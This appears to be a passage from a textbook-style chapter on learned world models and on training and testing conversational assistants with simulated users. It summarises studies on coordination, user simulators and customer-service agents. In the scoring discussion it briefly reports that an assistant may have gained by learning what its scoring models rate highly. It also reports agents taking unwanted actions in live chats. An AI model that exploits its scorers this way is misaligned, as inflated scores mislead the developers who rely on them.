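A learned model often has to predict rewards as well as the next state. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) extend the simulation lemma to separate errors in predicted rewards from errors in predicted states. They assume that each action in a given state has only one possible outcome and that small changes in the state have limited effects.

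Let ε_dyn be the model's largest error about the next state and ε_rew its largest error about a reward. The constants L_f, L_r and L_π limit how fast the next state, the reward and the policy's action change. Suppose the imagined state is a distance d from the real one. The policy's actions then differ by at most L_π d, so after the next step the distance is at most L_f(1 + L_π)d + ε_dyn. A mistake about a reward affects only that reward, while a mistake about the state carries over into later steps. Adding up the discounted effects gives a limit on the error in the policy's value:

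ε_rew/(1−γ) + ε_dyn × γL_r(1 + L_π)/((1−γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π)))

Suppose γ is 0.9, L_f is 0.5, and L_r and L_π are both 1. The limit then multiplies an error in the reward by 10 and an error in the dynamics by 180. A smoother policy can make the same model safer to use. If the policy reacts half as sharply to changes in the state, so that L_π is 0.5, the multiplier on the dynamics error falls to about 42.

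The formula applies only when γL_f(1 + L_π) is less than 1, a condition much like the one for the Wasserstein bound. Abrupt events, such as a hero's death in Kieto's game, are hard to fit into such a theory. Even where the formula applies, the bound it gives is usually loose. The bound held in all 525 test cases but was typically about 65 times the actual error.

Timor and colleagues also used an artificial environment to measure how quickly each error shrinks with more data. Ten times as much data cut the squared error in rewards by about 89 per cent, but the squared error in the dynamics by only about 22 per cent. One likely reason is that a reward is a single number, while the next state consists of many. The exact rates depend on the environment and the networks, but a team in this position would soon gain little from collecting more reward data.

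The effect of a reward error also depends on whether it is random or systematic. Timor and colleagues prove that random errors that average to zero add noise to a standard method of improving the policy but do not bias it, and that more practice reduces this noise. More practice does not remove a systematic error. Kieto's model had a systematic error, although it came from the model's dynamics. The model overestimated how much experience heroes would gain, and the reward formula turned that excess into reward, so more imagined games would have reinforced the mistake.

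## Assistants trained with simulated users

The opponent in Kieto's imagined games was an almost exact copy of the real one. Nobody has such a copy of a person, but developers still often train conversational assistants on practice conversations in which another language model plays the user.

### The user as the environment

In a conversation, the state is everything written so far, and the assistant's action is its next reply. The user's answer produces the next state. The user's answers therefore correspond to the transition probabilities in the bus engine problem, and a language model that plays the user is a model of the environment. The assistant sees only what the user has written, so it also has to guess what the user wants.

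Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, split transitions that involve other people into two parts. Given the history so far,

P(next state | own action) = Σ P(others' actions | own action) × P(next state | everyone's actions)

where the sum covers everything the others might do. The factor before the multiplication sign describes the others' choices, and the one after it describes the rules, or what happens once everyone has acted. A simulator of a robot working alone can be wrong only about the rules. In a conversation, the rules are trivial, since the computer just adds each message to the transcript, so any error in the transitions is an error about the person.

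### Why practising with copies is riskier in cooperative games

Programs trained mainly against copies of themselves, a method called self-play, have beaten human experts at Go and StarCraft, even though people don't play like those copies. Carroll, Shah and colleagues suggested in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) that self-play succeeded because these games are competitive.

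In the zero-sum example, the program expects 3 points because it assumes the human will play optimally, but the human makes a mistake and the program gets 7. As in poker, an equilibrium strategy is safe whatever the human does, unlike a strategy tailored to a particular opponent. In the cooperative example, both players receive the same payoff. The program aims for an outcome worth 8, but the human makes a mistake and both get 1, the lowest payoff in the game.

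An assistant trained with simulated users can fail with a real person even if that person makes no mistakes. Two people who meet in a corridor can pass each other if both keep left or both keep right. A program that learned to keep left by training with copies of itself will bump into a competent partner who keeps right. This mismatch cannot happen in two-player zero-sum games, where any equilibrium strategy of one player is a best response to any equilibrium strategy of the other.

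Carroll and colleagues tested the idea in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks make and serve onion soup for shared points. They recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens, then trained one neural network to imitate the players in half of the games and another to imitate the players in the rest. An agent practised with the first imitator, whose moves were treated as part of the environment, and was tested with the second, which stood in for people. Self-play agents, which had trained with copies of themselves, scored very well with those copies but far worse with the second imitator. The agent that had practised with the first imitator did much better with the second.

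Sixty people also played with the agents. The agent trained with the imitator scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as high as the best of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people adapt to their partners. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, self-play agents usually kept to one direction and repeatedly collided with people going the other way until the people gave way.

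An inaccurate model of a person can also do harm. Carroll and colleagues tested a planning program that computed near-optimal responses to one model that imitated people, and the program got stuck in loops when they paired it with a second such model.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found that varying the environment in self-play helps but is not enough, because agents still develop habits that only their copies share. In a task where two agents had to meet at the same goal, agents trained by self-play on many maps scored about half as much with new partners on new maps as agents trained with many maps and many partners. In the cooking game Overcooked, the agent trained with both kinds of variety also scored highest in tests with 73 people, even though it had never trained in the two kitchens used and several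 of the other agents had.

Varying the partners is much like domain randomisation, and it can fail in the same way if the variations leave out the real case. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent whose training partners all made onion soup, because that was the quickest way to score. When a person preferred to make tomato soup, the agent spoiled the soup.

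### One assistant, four simulated users

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of simulated user matters. The training runs in their main comparison differed only in the simulated user. Every run started from the same small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and used the same learning method and reward. Two other language models scored each finished conversation from 0 to 10, and the average of their scores was the reward.

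All four simulated users came from one model with 14 billion parameters. The plain role-player, the most common kind, was told to act as a user with a given aim. A second role-player began with a real person's opening message, and a third did too but also had a randomly chosen personality, such as an impatient one. The researchers made the fourth by fine-tuning the model on what people had written in about 269,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models, and it also began with real opening messages.

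In the final test, 283 people each worked on a piece of writing, such as a blog post, with two unnamed assistants side by side. Each person exchanged at least five messages with the assistants, choosing the better reply each time and continuing the conversation from it.

| Comparison | Share of choices won by the assistant named first | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the plain role-player, against the original assistant | 50.6% | 46.5 to 54.9 |
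| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against the original assistant | 58.1% | 54.3 to 61.8 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against trained with the plain role-player | 57.3% | 53.4 to 61.1 |

Training with the plain role-player raised the assistant's average score in conversations with that simulated user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people saw no overall improvement.

Suh and colleagues also tested the assistants with simulated users that were not used in training, to see whether such gains depend on which simulated user an assistant trained with. One of these was a second fine-tuned user, based on conversations from a different period with different ChatGPT models. The table shows average scores out of 100.

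| Simulated user in the test | Original assistant | Trained with the plain role-player | Trained with the role-player with personalities | Trained with the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with personalities | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned user | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

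The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user did best in every row, even with role-players it had not encountered in training. Testing only with the plain role-player would have shown almost no difference between the assistants, while testing with the fine-tuned users showed a gap of about ten points. Trying several simulated users is therefore an easy way to detect a policy that has adapted too closely to one of them.

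The scores are also too high. The assistant trained with the plain role-player gained 12 points even when talking to the fine-tuned user, yet people did not prefer it to the original assistant. Part of its gain may therefore have come from learning what the scoring models rate highly. This cannot easily explain the differences between the assistants, since the same models scored all of them.

The human study is also limited because it compared the fine-tuned user only with the plain role-player, which lacked real opening messages as well as fine-tuning. The other role-players were included only in the automated tests. One of these tests, WildBench, uses 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes the last reply and other language models check it against a list of requirements. The trained assistant's win rate against the original assistant was 55.4 per cent after training with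 the plain role-player, 59.9 per cent with real opening messages added, 61.3 per cent with personalities added as well, and 68.4 per cent with the fine-tuned user. WildBench may favour the fine-tuned user somewhat because its conversations come from the same collection as the fine-tuning data, although the two sets do not overlap.

The fine-tuned simulated user helped most with creative writing, role play and editing, and made no significant difference in mathematics or coding. This makes sense, because whether a proof or program is correct depends little on how the user reacts.

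Making the role-player larger had little effect. With personalities included, the assistant trained with a newer 14-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 60.0 per cent against the original assistant, and the one trained with a 32-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 63.3 per cent. With fine-tuned users of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the win rates were 67.9, 68.4 and 75.0 per cent, so nearly all the improvement came between 14 and 32 billion. Suh and colleagues suggest that a more capable role-player writes more fluently but not more like a person, whereas a larger fine-tuned model predicts real users' messages better.

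### How simulated customers differ from people

Developers also use simulated users to test finished agents. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks about flights and online orders. The people played customers with the same instructions as the simulated users, and the agent was always GPT-5.2. The table compares the people's messages with those of one simulated user, GPT-4o.

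| Share of messages with | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| A polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| An expression of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give more information at the start and complain less. In one task, the customer had to return an air purifier. GPT-4o, as the customer, answered in full sentences and finished in three turns, while a person typed fragments such as a name and a postcode and needed eight.

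These differences made the agent look better. It completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people. With most of the general-purpose simulated users it completed more, up to 77.8 per cent with the most favourable. More capable models did not reliably behave more like people.

The agent did worse with four models fine-tuned for user simulation or human-like behaviour than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions rather than to greater realism. Suh and colleagues expect their own fine-tuned user to have similar trouble with such tasks because they trained it on open-ended chats. Fine-tuning on human data may therefore not produce a good simulated user for situations outside that data.

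If simulated users inflate every agent's success rate equally, the inflation causes no transfer loss. Zhou and colleagues tested only one agent with people, so they could not check whether the inflation was equal across agents.

The measure of success was itself imperfect. An automatic check compared the final state of the company's database with the expected one. Of the conversations that failed this check, people rated 70.6 per cent as successful, and they rated a third of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Using a language model as the judge did not solve the problem, because GPT-5.1 rated the agent much more human-like than people did, and its answers were also more favourable on whether it would use the agent again.

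Instructing a simulated user to be more difficult can make one trait more realistic and another less so. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually and express doubt, the share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the human figure of 11 per cent. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 per cent, further from the human figure of 6 per cent, and overall similarity to people decreased.

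*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) automates the search for such instructions. A program writes varied personalities for the simulated users, and the search keeps versions whose conversations resemble those of real people and cover much of their variety. The researchers then fine-tuned one agent on successful conversations with ordinary simulated users, and a second on a mixture that included conversations with the varied ones. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the second agent completed 36.4 per cent of tasks and the first completed 29.5 per cent. With so few chats, this gap could easily be due to chance. The second agent took unwanted actions in 10.2 per cent of chats, compared with 18.6 per cent for the first.

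### Knowing the rules but not the other players

Diplomacy, a board game about war in Europe, lets researchers measure errors about the rules separately from errors about other people. Seven players write their orders in secret, and the rules determine the combined result. Ni and colleagues fine-tuned language models on records of human games and asked them to predict the next board. The models only had to apply the rules when they received everyone's orders, but they also had to anticipate the other six players when they received just one player's orders.

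| Training examples for a model with 8 billion parameters | Boards predicted exactly, all orders known | Boards predicted exactly, one player's orders known |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| 320,000 | 93.8% | 24.4% |

With sixteen times as much data, most of the errors about the rules disappeared, but predictions that required guessing the other players' orders hardly improved. Some of the error in those predictions is unavoidable, since even a perfect model could not predict with certainty which of several reasonable orders a player had secretly chosen.

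Ni and colleagues then had a program play ten rounds inside a smaller fine-tuned model, and replayed the program's orders in the real game against six computer opponents. A game counted as a success if the program ended with at least as many supply centres, the territories that players compete for, as it had at the start. When the model generated the opponents' orders itself, the success rate was 82.8 per cent inside the model but only 41.2 per cent in the real game. When the model was given the opponents' orders, the rates were 55.8 and 50.8 per cent. Most of the overestimate therefore came from the model's simulation of the opponents.

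The same program succeeded in 65.0 per cent of games when it played the real game directly. But this comparison exaggerates the harm from a bad model, because the replayed orders could not respond to what happened on the board.

In another test, the program received the real board position before every move and used the model to choose among several sets of orders. When the model was not given the opponents' orders, choosing among more sets raised the predicted gain but not the real one, which is consistent with the optimizer's curse.

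Imagined games were still useful for training. A policy that learned from 1,000 successful real games succeeded 47.5 per cent of the time. Adding 1,000 imagined games raised this to 53.5 per cent, close to the 54.0 per cent reached by adding 1,000 more real ones instead. All the opponents in these planning and training tests were computer programs with fixed policies, so the results may not hold against people, who can adapt.

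### What simulated users are good for

The main argument for simulated users is practical. Suh and colleagues paid each participant $10, and at that price 100,000 practice conversations would cost $1 million. Simulation also spares people dealing with a half-trained assistant that may behave badly. And researchers can repeat an experiment changing only the assistant, whereas a person who has done a task once will approach it differently the next time.

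Zhou and colleagues consider simulated users valuable for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons between agents. They recommend then testing the agents with people on a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject and both easy and hard cases, and reporting whether the agents' ranking changes. Agreement among several simulated users makes a result more credible, but they think any claim about real users still needs a test with people.

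As with Kieto's world model, training can lead the assistant into situations that the original data did not cover, where the simulated user is less realistic. Suh and colleagues suggest two remedies also used with world models: retraining the simulated user on new conversations with people, and simulating only a few turns from the middle of real conversations. But an assistant that practises on only one or two simulated turns at a time may never learn that asking a clarifying question can prevent problems later.
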